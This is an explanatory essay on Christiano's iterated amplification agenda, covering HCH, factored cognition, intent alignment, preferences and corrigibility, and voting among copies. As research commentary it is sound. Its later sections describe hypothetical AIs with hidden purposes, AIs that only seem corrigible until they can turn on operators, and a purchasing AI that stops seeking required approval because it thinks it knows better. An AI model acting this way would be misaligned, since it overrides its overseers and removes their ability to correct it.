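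The boiler example uses what people now call weak HCH. Helpers receive questions from above in the tree and send answers back up, and a helper's job ends when it has answered. According to *Epistemology of HCH*, the original idea came to be called "weak" after Christiano extended it in an essay on "strong HCH". In the strong form, Hugh can go back to a helper, who remembers their earlier exchange. Messages can also contain pointers that let the recipient contact another copy elsewhere in the tree.

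In the weak tree above, two copies ask separately how much heat the school uses. If they word the question differently, the boiler copy might be told 100,000 units and the heat pump copy 120,000. The heat pump would seem to cost £8,400 a year to run, the ten-year saving would fall to £16,000, and Hugh would advise against buying it. He wouldn't notice the mismatch, because only the yearly costs reach him. In the strong form, the boiler copy could send Hugh a pointer to the helper who estimated the heat, and Hugh could pass it on to the heat pump copy.

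In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu describes the strong form a little differently, as a tree whose members can talk to each other directly and read and write to a shared memory. This is a useful simplification. Pointers make something like a shared memory possible, since one helper can keep notes and anyone with a pointer to that helper can ask for them.

The extra communication makes a large difference in theory. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* ranks training proposals by the hardest class of problems they could solve under ideal conditions. Imitating the weak form reaches EXP, the problems a computer can solve in time that grows exponentially with the problem's size. Imitating the strong form reaches R, which covers every yes-or-no problem a computer can settle, however long it takes. Zhu likewise writes that the strong form could carry out any computation. But these results depend on each person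 doing their part reliably, so they are a poor guide to how people would cope with a messy problem.

Letting helpers remember earlier exchanges may also have a drawback. One reader pointed out on the forum that if such a helper is already more capable than the person, the person has little reason to split the question and could just keep asking the same helper to make more progress. This might still work, but it would amount to one model thinking for a long time, which would lose whatever safety came from dividing the work.

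Zhu wrote in July 2018 that most people took HCH to mean the weak form, whereas Christiano now always meant the strong one, a change from his earlier usage. People continued to confuse the two. In a September 2019 forum discussion, an alignment researcher said that weak HCH is a single chain, with each copy consulting only one other. The person asking pointed to Zhu's description of a branching tree. The researcher reread the sources and agreed with Zhu that both forms branch.

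In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Nguyen replaces Hugh with a woman called Rosa, who has a task too big for her memory and her lifetime. Rosa gives parts of it to copies of herself, who give smaller parts to further copies. The copies can put pointers in their messages, so this is close to the strong form of HCH, though Nguyen doesn't call it that.

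Nguyen calls HCH "a proof of concept for a powerful and safe amplification process" in a heading, but in the text below it she writes that *showing* HCH to be powerful and safe would be a proof of concept for AI systems that use similar methods. In other words, nobody had shown it yet, and she explains that even if somebody did, the result might not carry over from humans to AI. She also reports an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher. The smallest parts of HCH are ordinary people, so any superhuman ability has to come from the way they work together. If working together can change them that much, it might also make a group of well-meaning people harmful.

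### How HCH differs from amplification

Zhu gives two warnings about how HCH relates to the systems that developers would train. First, readers should picture a cautious and helpful AI assistant in each box of the tree instead of a human, like the improved Wolfram Alpha that his version of the training starts with. Second, no trained agent ever thinks like an HCH. A distilled model works out its answers in whatever way it learned in training, and the closest thing to HCH is the amplified team, which splits up tasks among copies. Zhu admits that he is still confused about the sense in which an HCH would approve of the agent's thinking and what this implies for the agent's abilities.

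The first warning is hard to reconcile with Christiano's essay, where the boxes contain Hugh, or with Zhu's reference a few lines earlier to "an infinite tree of humans-in-boxes". It makes more sense if HCH is a procedure that works with any reasoner. Zhu writes about the HCH of a simple AI assistant and of a human who doesn't know calculus. On this reading, Christiano's essay describes the HCH of a person, and the warning is about the HCH of whatever assistant the developers start from. But Zhu doesn't explain this shift.

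One reader commented that they were still confused about the difference between HCH and the amplification step after reading the FAQ. They had originally thought that the person was helped by copies of themselves in HCH and by models from the previous round in amplification, but Zhu's first warning seemed to rule this out. They then guessed that the difference was depth, since HCH can keep splitting questions forever.

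Both guesses were good. Apparently the same reader raised them again in the September 2019 discussion and got an answer. HCH is a theoretical ideal that nobody can build. Iterated amplification approximates it by training a model to behave like a tree of limited depth, which increases as training goes on.

In the boiler example, the first model, A[0], learns to answer the small questions at level 3, such as how much heat the school uses. Amplification lets Hugh consult copies of A[0], and together they can answer the level 2 question about running the boiler. Distillation trains A[1] to give that answer without help. Hugh then consults copies of A[1] to answer the question about saving money, and A[2] learns to answer it alone. Each round of amplification puts Hugh above a single layer of model copies, but A[2] now gives the answers that a three-level tree of Hughs would have given. After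 enough rounds, a model would match a tree of any depth.

This holds exactly only if each model copies its team perfectly. Christiano usually had reinforcement learning in mind for distillation, and a model trained that way can reach a good answer in a quite different way from its team. Zhu's second warning is therefore sound. His first is misleading as a description of HCH, and it removed a distinction that this reader had more or less understood.

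When Christiano first defined HCH, he distinguished the ideal from systems that people might build. One buildable version is a prediction program that guesses what a person would say after consulting that same program. Another is a reinforcement learning program that looks for the answer a person would rate most highly after consulting the program. Neither version can be more capable than the program inside it. Christiano guessed that the second could probably match its program's full ability and that the first probably couldn't. He also expected that a more guarded person would get less out of the system but would be more likely to keep it in line with their interests.

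### Could an ordinary person prove Fermat's last theorem?

A commenter asked Christiano what HCH could do with ten levels, ten questions per copy and one day of thought for each copy. Christiano's rough guess was that it could "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if the copies could use pointers. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. Such a tree contains 1,111,111,111 copies, which together do about three million years of work, though none works for more than a day. The commenter objected that a day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus and asked what a typical copy would spend the day doing, but Christiano didn't reply.

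Zhu argues more generally that time is the only limit. He claims that every difficult insight comes from a chain of smaller, easier ones. A reasoner above a certain threshold, which he calls a universal reasoner, can therefore work out arbitrarily complex things given enough time to reflect. He reports that Christiano places chimps below the threshold and most people past some level of intelligence above it.

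His example is Fermat's last theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Zhu asks whether a person with an IQ of 120 who knows only arithmetic could ever prove it. He offers four premises:

1. A person with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove the theorem in 2,000 years.
2. A person with an IQ of 160 could make as much intellectual progress in 100 years as the person with an IQ of 180 could in one.
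3. A person with an IQ of 140 could do in 100 years what the person with an IQ of 160 could do in one.
4. A person with an IQ of 120 could do in 100 years what the person with an IQ of 140 could do in one.

The person with an IQ of 160 then needs 200,000 years, the person with an IQ of 140 needs 20 million, and the person with an IQ of 120 needs 2 billion (2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100).

The multiplication is correct, but the premises have to be stronger than they first seem. The second premise must be true of every one of the 2,000 years, including the year with the hardest idea. If it is true only of a typical year, the person with an IQ of 160 might keep up for 1,999 of them and never get through the other one. The third and fourth premises must also hold throughout, while the slower person is working with ideas that a much more able person came up with. If the premises do mean this, the conclusion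 follows, but they then assume most of what the argument was meant to establish, which is that a less able person is only slower.

The exact ratios matter much less. If each step took 1,000 years instead of 100, the total would be 2 trillion years, which is still finite. But the argument fails if even one step is impossible, and the arithmetic can't rule that out. The same arithmetic gives 200 billion years for an IQ of 100 and 20 trillion for an IQ of 80, yet if Christiano is right about chimps, more time stops helping below some level of intelligence. Zhu needs some other reason to think an IQ of 120 is above that level.

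The first premise also has weak support. Zhu finds it plausible because people with IQs below 180 made most of the progress in mathematics. But those were many people who noticed different things and taught each other, while he is asking about one person working alone.

Even if the whole argument succeeds, it is about one person who thinks for 2 billion years with an unbroken memory, whereas HCH consists of many copies who each think briefly. Adding three more levels to Christiano's ten-level tree would provide enough work, about 3 billion years of it, but a day's work from each of a trillion copies may not add up to anything like one very long life.

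One forum commenter found it easiest to ask in turn what a person would gain from thinking for a very long time, whether HCH would bring the same benefits, and whether iterated amplification would bring the same benefits as HCH. The commenter's example was a business owner who can't write a good contract but could after studying the law for a year. Zhu's argument bears only on the first of these questions. Another participant asked where anyone got the idea that a crowd of copies would be like one person with more time. Somebody, apparently Christiano, confirmed elsewhere that this was the hope, and added, "We don't know if all will go well."

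Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking, set out one way to get from short thinkers to a long thought. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* calls it iteration, and writes three steps of it as

f(x, n=3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init")))

Here x is the problem, H is a person with a short time to work, and the number is how many calls are left. The innermost H works first, starting from nothing, and hands a partial answer to the next H, who improves it and hands it on. Each can also leave notes for the next, if there is time to write and read them. The alternative is recursion, in which each H can call on further copies up to some overall limit. Without a limit, this becomes HCH. In both cases, whatever a person would have learned over the years has to fit into notes, questions and answers. Some of it would fit easily, but a feeling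 that one approach is more promising than another might not.

### Can people split up any hard task?

Solving a hard task by splitting it into subtasks for separate workers is called factored cognition. HCH can be as powerful as its supporters hope only if this works for nearly everything that matters. (Christiano also hoped that limiting what each worker sees would make the system more secure.)

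Go is an easy problem to split. Zhu explains that an HCH can give each possible move to a copy, who gives each possible reply to another copy, and so on until the games end. The copies need to know only the rules. But an empty board has 361 possible first moves, which lead to 129,960 sequences of two moves and about 47 million of three. An unlimited tree can explore them all, but a real system can't. Even a perfect split is therefore useless to a real system without distillation, which trains it to recognize which moves to ignore.

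For image recognition, Zhu suggests that copies could look for visual features that people have clear concepts of. One copy might look for pointed ears and another for whiskers. This works as far as people can name what they see. When a copy has to decide whether a small dark patch is part of an ear, it may need the rest of the picture, and splitting the image further would make the job harder.

Translation is harder still, because people often know that a sentence sounds right without knowing why. Zhu recalls Christiano suggesting that at some point the system would have to rely on a statistical regularity, such as X commonly leading to Y, without breaking it down further. This is probably the sensible answer, but it is a significant concession, because some of the smallest pieces would then be patterns that a model had learned from data, and a person couldn't check them by reasoning through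 them.

Some tasks also need knowledge the person at the start doesn't have. Zhu asks how the HCH of somebody who doesn't know calculus could design a rocket. He thinks the weak form would struggle but the strong form might manage by building up knowledge in its shared memory, with each person contributing a little, like an ant in a colony. He admits he is confused about the details here too.

Nguyen gives pregnancy as an example of a task that can't be split, since nine people can't do in one month what takes one person about nine. She thinks that writing poetry and finding a mathematical proof intuitively seem similar. The comparison is not quite right, because HCH doesn't have to finish sooner. Its copies can work one after another, as they do in Ought's iteration. Pregnancy is a problem for HCH because nobody can hand it over halfway through, whereas a mathematician can at least partly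 hand over a half-finished proof.

Her stronger, more general worry is that some tasks may need what she calls global integration, meaning that one mind has to go through all the relevant information. Writing a poem might be such a task, if changing one line affects how all the others read. Zhu, by contrast, uses mathematics as an example of a task that can be split. The copies think of possible approaches, try each one, and treat whatever remains as a new problem. They find approaches by looking at features of the problem and asking whether they have solved anything similar. But noticing that two problems are similar is often the hard part, and Zhu's method leaves it to a single copy without making it much easier.

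Nguyen also reports Wei Dai's concern that HCH might be much better at some tasks than at others. For example, it might be easier to break the design of more destructive nuclear weapons into smaller tasks than to do the same for the search for ways to help people cooperate. A system built on this method could then make the world more dangerous even if every worker in it meant well.

Examples like these can't show how far splitting works, and the toy experiment OpenAI published in 2018 used a program in place of people. Ought set out to test the question with real people. Zhu wrote in 2018 that Ought was gathering data on how people break tasks down, and that if the work succeeded there would be plenty of public examples to learn from. A year later, Nguyen still described Ought as trying to find out how powerful factored cognition with real people could become. Neither writer had results to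 report.

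## What "alignment", "preferences" and "corrigibility" meant

Christiano used "alignment", "preferences" and "approval" in narrow senses, some of which he changed over time. Because these are also ordinary words, newcomers could misunderstand him without noticing, whereas they would know to look up an unfamiliar term like "HCH".

Eight of the eleven entries in Dai's *List of resolved confusions about IDA* concern alignment, preferences or corrigibility. Many of the headings are written as equations, such as "alignment = intent alignment". Dai thought he might still be confused about some of these points, and left readers to judge from the discussions he linked to. The idea for the list came partly from a conversation with Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team about how awkward it is to summarise a debate one has taken part in. Summarising confusions that had already been resolved seemed less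 of a problem. People kept using the list for years, and a comment on Dai's page of short posts linked to it as recently as 14 February 2026.

### Alignment means trying

In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), Christiano calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. He compares it to a human assistant who is doing their best for the operator. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not know that the operator would mind it. They might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano would still call this assistant aligned, because he uses the word to describe motives, not knowledge or ability.

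In his example, A thinks H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. A is trying to do what H wants but is wrong about what that is. Philosophers would say that A is aligned *de dicto* (it aims at "whatever H wants") but not *de re* (it doesn't aim at the particular thing H wants, which is oranges). Christiano's definition uses the *de dicto* reading.

Nguyen explains the same distinction in *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* with the example of a user who wants a wall painted blue. The intent-aligned AI aims to paint the wall in the colour the user wants. It remains aligned even if it wrongly concludes that the colour is green, or is bad at painting. Another AI might aim to paint the wall blue. It would do the job correctly, but if the user changed their mind and asked for yellow, it would still aim for blue.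 Nguyen's example is faithful to the essay and in one way more helpful than the apples, since it shows that an AI can do exactly what someone wants without being aligned in Christiano's sense.

Christiano admitted that his definition was extremely imprecise. It isn't obvious what an AI is "trying" to do, and he thought it a mistake to infer this from its training objective. Evolution selected humans for having descendants, but people aren't necessarily trying to have as many as possible. He considered "what H wants" even more problematic, and saw clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

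One commenter asked whether an AI is aligned if it tries to do what its user wants but mistreats conscious minds inside a simulation. In the commenter's example, programmers write a fixed procedure for working out what the user wants, and it generally works well but fails to discover that the user objects to such mistreatment. The commenter pointed out that there is a great range of possible errors between this and an error over a bag of apples. Christiano's definition doesn't separate them, because an AI can be trying to do what the user wants however serious its mistake is.

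Christiano originally described his problem as part of "the AI control problem", following the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. At that time he used "the alignment problem" for building AI systems that share human values, which could include working out what those values are. He changed his terms after some people objected to "control". Meanwhile the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that had worked on AI safety for longer, called a system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Under that definition, an AI that buys the wrong fruit or mistreats simulated minds by mistake is not aligned.

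A commenter described to Christiano how this could mislead readers. If somebody wrote that they were cautiously optimistic about his work, a reader who remembered MIRI's definition might conclude that the larger problem was easier than anyone meant to suggest. Christiano replied that he had thought of the two definitions as practically equivalent research goals, but he agreed that he could reasonably be more careful. According to Dai, he sometimes shortened "intent alignment" to "alignment" even after he had settled on the longer term. Readers had good reason to take the word in its broader sense, since other researchers used it that way and Christiano's own usage had changed.

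### Catastrophic mistakes

Nguyen did make her own error about the agenda's scope. Near the start of her overview, she writes that Christiano is looking for an AI design that avoids catastrophic mistakes. He commented that he wasn't really aiming for this, "just to avoid intentional catastrophic actions". His essay with the narrower definition had been available for more than a year when she wrote. Her seven-sentence summary, a page or so earlier, had described the goal correctly, as an AI that "never intentionally optimises for something harmful to us".

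Nguyen gives two examples of mistakes that a reasonably competent AI should not make, and they show the difference between failures of competence and failures of intent. In the first, the AI fails to paint a wall and knocks the house down. In the second, it paints the wall perfectly and also plants a bomb. If the first AI was doing its best to paint, it failed because it lacked competence, and intent alignment would not have saved the house. The bomb is much harder to explain unless the AI had some other aim, and Christiano wanted to prevent this kind of disaster.

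Nguyen then argued that the agenda would have to make the AI competent as well as well-intentioned. Christiano answered that people could instead decline to use a well-intentioned AI where its failures would be catastrophic, just as they would with a well-intentioned human assistant. This is sensible, but it makes safety depend partly on the judgement of whoever deploys the system, and a developer in a hurry may judge poorly.

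In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu had already correctly distinguished trying to cause a catastrophe from causing one by mistake. His imagined questioner objects that an assistant might make many subtle mistakes that together cause a catastrophe. Zhu replies that people might do this too, and that the agenda aims only for an assistant that doesn't *try* to cause one.

### Which preferences count

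An aligned AI tries to do what its operator wants, but people often want one thing now and would want another if they thought about it. Dai explains that by "preferences" Christiano usually means someone's "actual" preferences, which might be the ones they would arrive at after thinking for a long time with the help of AI assistants. He doesn't mean the preferences they would state if asked today or reveal through their current choices. The two kinds are usually called preferences-on-reflection and preferences-as-elicited.

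Christiano also distinguished short-term preferences from long-term ones, and the combined phrase "short-term preferences-on-reflection" puzzled people because it sounds contradictory. The phrase is consistent because "short-term" refers to what should happen next, while "on reflection" refers to how much thought goes into deciding that.

A commenter on Dai's list illustrated this with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess much as AlphaGo Zero learned Go. Its long-term preference is to win the game, its short-term preference is the move its network suggests immediately, and its short-term preference-on-reflection is the move it would choose after an enormous search. Someone replied that for a reasonable program, full reflection would give the true probability of winning after each possible move, and that there are also intermediate degrees of reflection.

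With invented numbers, a human player might judge two moves like this:

| Move | Chance of winning, at a glance | Chance of winning, after long analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Take the queen | 80% | 30% |
| Move the rook | 55% | 65% |

In both columns the player wants to win, and the preference is about the next move. At a glance the player prefers to take the queen, so an assistant that followed this elicited preference would take it. On reflection the player prefers to move the rook, so an assistant that followed the preference-on-reflection would move it, or at least explain that the player would prefer that move after more thought. Another commenter on the list imagined an AI giving this kind of explanation, telling its user that the action they had asked for was not the one they would really prefer.

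The word "narrow" also caused confusion. Dai writes that Christiano once used "short-term preferences" and "narrow preferences" interchangeably but later stopped. The same commenter took narrow preferences to be the opposite of reflective ones, so that an AI following them would do what you said even if you would regret it. Another reader replied that, as far as they knew, Christiano had never meant to introduce narrow preferences. He used "narrow" to describe value learning, which means training an AI to learn what people value. Narrow value learning covers a person's more immediate goals, while ambitious value learning covers what they ultimately care about. A narrow learner watching a chess player might learn that the player wants to protect the king, but an ambitious one would also have to learn why the player spends so much time on chess.

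The confusion persisted further down the same comments, where someone suggested adding "narrow" to one of Dai's headings and took Christiano to be hoping for an AI that served people's short-term preferences and "not just" their narrow ones. Readers shouldn't be blamed for the mistake, because it began with Christiano's own wording.

One commenter found it odd that the ideal version was called simply "preferences" while the ordinary version had a longer, more confusing name. Christiano hadn't explained the choice in detail, but he had given one reason when discussing "strategy stealing". (This phrase, also on Dai's list, comes from game theory. Christiano used it to mean finding strategies as good as someone else's for gaining resources and influence, not copying them.) An AI that does this for its user may act in ways the user can't follow. The user wants to stay well informed and in control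 but may be unable to tell whether they still are, so asking them won't show whether the AI has satisfied that preference.

There is good reason to look beyond what people say they want, but reflection has its own problems. Christiano called it debatable whether a person's actual preferences are the ones they would report after some ideal process of reflection. The reflecting person might be selfish and have values opposed to the original person's, and perhaps no process gives the right answer.

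A related problem came up in a discussion under Zhu's FAQ. Should an assistant count as aligned if it does only what a very weak-willed operator approves of? Such an operator may approve of another hour of television at midnight and regret it the next morning. Someone, apparently Christiano, replied that people's values are not very precise until combined with some way of deliberating. He expected to reach somewhat different values by writing than by talking to himself, but expected such differences to shrink as the deliberation went on. An AI that serves preferences-on-reflection therefore has to predict the result of a process that nobody has fully specified.

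### A rating from 1 to 5

Christiano also wrote about approval-directed agents, which take the actions they expect their overseer to approve of most. These are closely related to "act-based agents", another term whose meaning changed. Dai believes "act-based" used to describe a simpler AI that tries to do the sort of thing a human would do. By 2019 most people used it for an AI that serves somebody's short-term preferences-on-reflection, which he remarks no longer seems particularly "act-based".

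Zhu uses approval to answer the objection that human values are too complicated for an AI to learn. He replies that the AI isn't learning our values. For each action, it tries to score well on something like the 1-to-5 rating we would give it "if we just saw it act". The rating scale is easy to remember, and it supports his immediate point, since people don't need a theory of ethics to give a 1 to an AI that tries to kill its user.

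But rating an action on sight is close to the "at a glance" column in the chess table. A casual spectator might rate taking the queen 5 and moving the rook 2, and an AI that learned from this spectator would take the queen. Zhu mentions manipulation together with killing as something we would obviously disapprove of, but we can disapprove of manipulation only if we notice it, and good manipulation may look like helpful advice. Zhu adds in the rest of the FAQ that the overseer questions the agent about its reasons in great detail, and that trusted AI assistants do most of the inspecting. The rating is a useful simplification for anyone who reads that far, but a reader who stops at the rating will think that the AI serves preferences-as-elicited, which Christiano usually did not mean.

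Nguyen explains "short-term" more clearly. She warns that it doesn't restrict the AI to things it can achieve soon, so the AI can carry out a plan that takes years as long as the user endorses it now. If the user changes their mind, the AI stops, even if the user would have been glad of the result ten years later.

Nguyen then gives her reason: "the user always knows better than the AI." In the chess example the AI knows better, and it can serve the player's reflective preferences only because it does. She is right that the AI should still stop when the player objects, but the reason is that most people, however long they reflected, would want an AI to stop when they told it to. Her explanation fits a different kind of preference from the reflective preferences in this example.

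Christiano said "the key thing" in her account was that an AI can fairly easily work out that its user would not currently approve of losing power to it. He added a point she had left out, about how seeking approval affects an AI's ability. A beginner who had to approve a chess program's moves would reject its brilliant sacrifices, but a judge who plays better than the program can see where a sacrifice leads, so the program loses nothing by seeking approval. Christiano therefore thought that maximising approval might be acceptable within iterated amplification, where the overseer is supposed to be stronger than the model, even if it would be too limiting on its own.

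### Corrigibility and how to get it

Corrigibility is roughly an AI's disposition to let people correct it and to keep them informed and in control. Dai once took Christiano to mean that a corrigible AI is one that acts on somebody's short-term preferences. He later realised that he had confused a property with a method of achieving it. The property is something like letting a person modify the AI. Acting on that person's short-term preferences is one way to achieve this, because most people would prefer to be able to modify their AI.

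Dai wasn't the only one to conflate the method with the kind of corrigibility it produces. He notes that Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, had used "act-based corrigibility" for both.

The distinction matters because the method can fail to produce the property. Suppose an AI does the purchasing for a small company, and the manager has told it to ask her before spending more than £1,000. The AI understands the instruction, but it serves what she would want on reflection. It concludes that after enough thought she would prefer a summary every Friday and no interruptions, so it stops asking. Dai describes two ways this can happen. The AI may have worked out her actual preferences incorrectly, or it may be right that they don't include corrigibility. In the second case, he adds, she would presumably want something even better. This is only limited comfort to the manager, because she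 can't tell which of the two has happened when the AI stops asking.

Zhu describes corrigibility as an attitude of the AI, something closer to "alignment + extreme caution about whether it's aligned and cautious enough". Such an AI would ask the manager before changing the arrangement, because it would worry that it had misjudged her. Zhu needs the extra caution because small misunderstandings could build up over many rounds of training, though this leaves open whether the caution itself would last. His account of what makes the AI willing to let people act on it fits reasonably well with Dai's, which is about what people are able to do to the AI.

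### Does corrigibility imply alignment?

Zhu's definition of corrigibility includes alignment, so a corrigible AI is also an aligned one. In April 2018 Nguyen reported that Christiano held a similar view, that corrigibility implied intent alignment but an intent-aligned AI was not necessarily corrigible. She quoted his example, which he seems to have given to a commenter who couldn't tell the two ideas apart. Somebody builds an AI that effectively pursues an indirect definition of their long-term values. The AI would be aligned but not corrigible, because it would probably take power away from this person in the short term to expand faster and keep them safer.

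Nguyen had reported Christiano's view correctly, but by the time Christiano read the draft, he no longer stood by the first half. He commented, "I don't really think this is true (though I may well have said it)."

He might have given up the claim because it is hard to defend if corrigibility only means letting people make changes. An ordinary chess program lets anyone switch it off or rewrite it, but it isn't trying to do what anybody wants. The claim is more plausible if corrigibility includes actively keeping people informed, because an AI that does this is already doing much of what they want.

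Whether an aligned AI must be corrigible depends on which preferences it is aligned with. If they are the person's long-term values, the AI may have good reason to take control from the person. If they are short-term preferences-on-reflection, and the person would still want to be in charge after thinking it over, an AI that takes control isn't doing what the person wants.

Christiano told Nguyen that neither implication was very important and suggested cutting the passage. He cared about three other claims: an intent-aligned agent will try to be corrigible if he wants it to be, it will probably succeed if being corrigible is easy, and corrigibility seems to be enough for a good outcome. Only the first follows from his definition of alignment. The argument depends heavily on the second, because an AI that tries to leave people in control but fails still counts as aligned.

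### Corrigible to whom?

In the thought experiments, H is usually one person who owns the AI, trains it and gives it work. Nguyen follows this pattern when she writes that a successful system would be "corrigible towards its current user". Dai considers "corrigible to the user", the typical description in 2019, very misleading. A real system would try to satisfy a combination of preferences from the end user, the developer or overseer, and perhaps the police or other government agencies.

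A customer might want to remove an AI assistant's refusal to help with forged documents. The company that trained and sells the assistant doesn't want this, and neither do the police. An assistant that was corrigible to the customer would allow the change. The assistant Dai describes would probably refuse, and he expects it to deny the user control over most other aspects of itself too.

Dai's sources for this entry include a talk by Christiano, so the entry reflects Christiano's own account rather than an outside objection. "User" is a useful simplification when one person fills every role, but it is wrong for a product with millions of customers. Zhu and Christiano more often wrote "operator", which is safer but leaves open who the operator is.

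Zhu acknowledged that this leaves much undecided. In one of his scenarios, two countries are in an AI arms race, and the one with the more powerful AI wins a war and sets up a world government. He counts this as better than extinction because humans remain in control, although most people in that world would not share in that control.

### How good the assistant had to be

Zhu says the agenda aims to build a tool that will "safely and substantially assist its operators". He contrasts this with a silver bullet that would prevent every nuclear war or make centuries of philosophical progress. He compares the tool to a team of 1,000 competent people working together for ten years, who could make real progress on such problems. An AI assistant might provide similar benefits much faster and at lower cost.

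A commenter on the FAQ objected that Christiano's goal was "much more ambitious". As the commenter understood it, Christiano wanted aligned systems that are at least 90% as efficient as competing unaligned systems, whatever objective they are given.

Giving substantial assistance and being competitive with unaligned AI are different standards. Suppose a company's staff can do 10 units of work in a month, a safe assistant raises this to 30, and a rival's unaligned AI can do 100 with the same resources. The safe assistant has tripled the company's output, which is substantial assistance, but the company is still far behind and has a strong reason to switch to unaligned AI. At 90 units it would have much less reason. Zhu makes the same point with an arms race, where the stakes are higher and neither country wants to limit the power of its AI.

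Zhu begins his answer, at least as it now stands, by promising assistants that are "competitive with unaligned AGI alternatives", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, a system that can do most kinds of intellectual work. The phrase about assistance comes a paragraph later, where he explains that the agenda won't solve everything. He stated the goal correctly, but the later phrase is easier to remember, and a reader who remembered only that would think the goal was much less ambitious.

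Christiano's comments to Nguyen support the higher one. He would count the agenda as a success if it produced models "competitive with the best AI people are making anywhere". He also described a partial success, in which the aligned AIs don't make full use of the available techniques, data and computing power but are still good enough to help people in important ways. An assistant that was only of substantial help would count as a partial success.

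## What was supposed to keep the trained systems safe

People who had followed the essays closely could still be unsure why iterated amplification was supposed to be safe. One commenter on *List of resolved confusions about IDA* had wavered between three possible explanations: the process starts from humans, who are safe, and amplification preserves that safety; corrigibility reinforces itself, so that a roughly corrigible AI becomes more corrigible; or researchers will invent separate techniques to prevent the worst failures. The commenter doubted that anyone had resolved the question and allowed that the answer might be "something else".

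### Where the three answers came from

The oldest argument for safety relied on safe humans. In early 2016, people discussing the scheme with Christiano pictured its basic worker as a copy of a person who could think for a day and read anything, so if the person was trustworthy, the copy would be too. That October, Christiano proposed showing each worker only tiny pieces of information, and such a worker would hardly think like a person. One long-standing participant took years to notice this and wished Christiano had published a post saying "WARNING: Throw out all your old intuitions!"

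Cotra's summary kept the older emphasis, since each of her rounds starts with an aligned agent and must preserve that alignment. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique that uses her notation, restates the argument that if every copy does its subtasks safely, the person can rely on the copies and concentrate on the larger task. It objects that "preserve alignment" isn't a valid concept, and that the method, like any other approach to alignment, depends on solving many other problems.

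The answer about corrigibility comes from Christiano's June 2017 essay on the subject, which describes a "broad basin of attraction", like a bowl in which a ball rolls to the bottom from wherever it lands. In *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, Zhu relies on this answer more than any other explainer does. He counts on the assistants' caution to stop misunderstandings from building up over many rounds. He expects that caution to grow, because an extremely cautious assistant tries to find out how things could go wrong, and what it finds makes it more cautious.

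In *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda*, Nguyen reports the same claim but adds a counterexample. An AI that maximizes approval might get more of it by working quickly and a little sloppily. It could then become less and less careful until it was no longer corrigible. A commenter under Zhu's FAQ suspected that the broad basin contained AIs that only *seem* corrigible until they have a chance to turn on their operators. Neither side had evidence from trained systems. Zhu reports that Christiano would be far more pessimistic about the whole agenda if corrigibility proved not to be learnable or robust.

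The answer about separate techniques comes from Christiano's February 2018 essay on worst-case performance. A model can do well on average and still fail disastrously on a rare input, so he wanted ways to rule such failures out. Nguyen devotes a long section to such techniques, and Zhu puts worst-case guarantees at the top of his list of open problems.

The commenter thought that Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticised Christiano's scheme on the assumption that its safety came from safe humans, and that Christiano had replied that it came from the worst-case techniques. This is mostly right. Yudkowsky was interested in exact imitation because a model that copies a good person exactly has that person's motives and no others. Ordinary training can't guarantee this. In his example, a trainer can easily test whether a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but not whether it also manipulates the computer's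 memory to send out mobile phone signals.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve this problem, but he thought it was implausible and wasn't relying on it. He would use informed oversight to recognise actions with a hidden purpose, and worst-case techniques to find situations in which the model would misbehave. Both need an overseer smarter than the model, which he hoped amplification would provide if the earlier rounds had gone well.

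His reply also includes a version of the argument from a safe start, and the three answers fit together better than the commenter feared. A safe start supplies the first trustworthy overseer, oversight and worst-case techniques protect each distillation, and corrigibility is meant to stop small flaws from growing. The answers seemed to compete because each explainer emphasised a different one.

### Voting among copies

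Amplification can make a system less reliable. Suppose a team consists of ten copies of a model, each with a 1% chance of failing, and one failure ruins the result. The team fails almost 10% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%). If the next model inherits this failure rate and ten copies of it form another team, that team will fail more often than not.

Christiano's remedy was reliability amplification, giving several copies the same task and combining their answers. Zhu's example is an agent that answers correctly 80% of the time. If three copies vote and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when all three are wrong (0.2³ = 0.8%) or when exactly two are (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 9.6%). The error rate therefore falls from 20% to 10.4% with three copies and to about 5.8% with five.

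But copies of one model are unlikely to make independent errors. The right-hand column below shows the results if one input in ten misleads every copy and errors on the other inputs are independent. A single copy is still wrong 20% of the time.

| Copies voting | Error rate if all errors are independent | Error rate if one input in ten misleads every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
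| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 10.4% |

Adding voters can bring the middle column arbitrarily close to zero, but the right-hand column never falls below 10%. Voting can even increase errors. If each copy gets a question wrong 60% of the time, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time and a majority of five 68%. A commenter on Christiano's essay raised this problem, then realised that it belonged to security amplification, the companion technique.

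Zhu describes reliability amplification as a way to get more correct answers, while Nguyen describes it as protection against a copy whose motives have gone bad. Nguyen's version is closer to the essay. Christiano wanted to reduce the chance of getting a badly motivated agent, and he told a commenter that an agent counts as benign only if it is benign on every input. Zhu's version is easier to follow, but it makes the technique look like ordinary error correction.

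Nguyen's example is Kim, who each year has a small chance of becoming someone who steals for fun, and who will probably steal at some point over 10,000 years. Nguyen therefore adds two copies of Kim every year and allows a theft only if most of them approve. If the yearly chance is 0.01%, one Kim has a 63% chance of changing within 10,000 years. If three fresh copies vote each year, the chance that a majority ever approves a theft in that time is about 0.03%.

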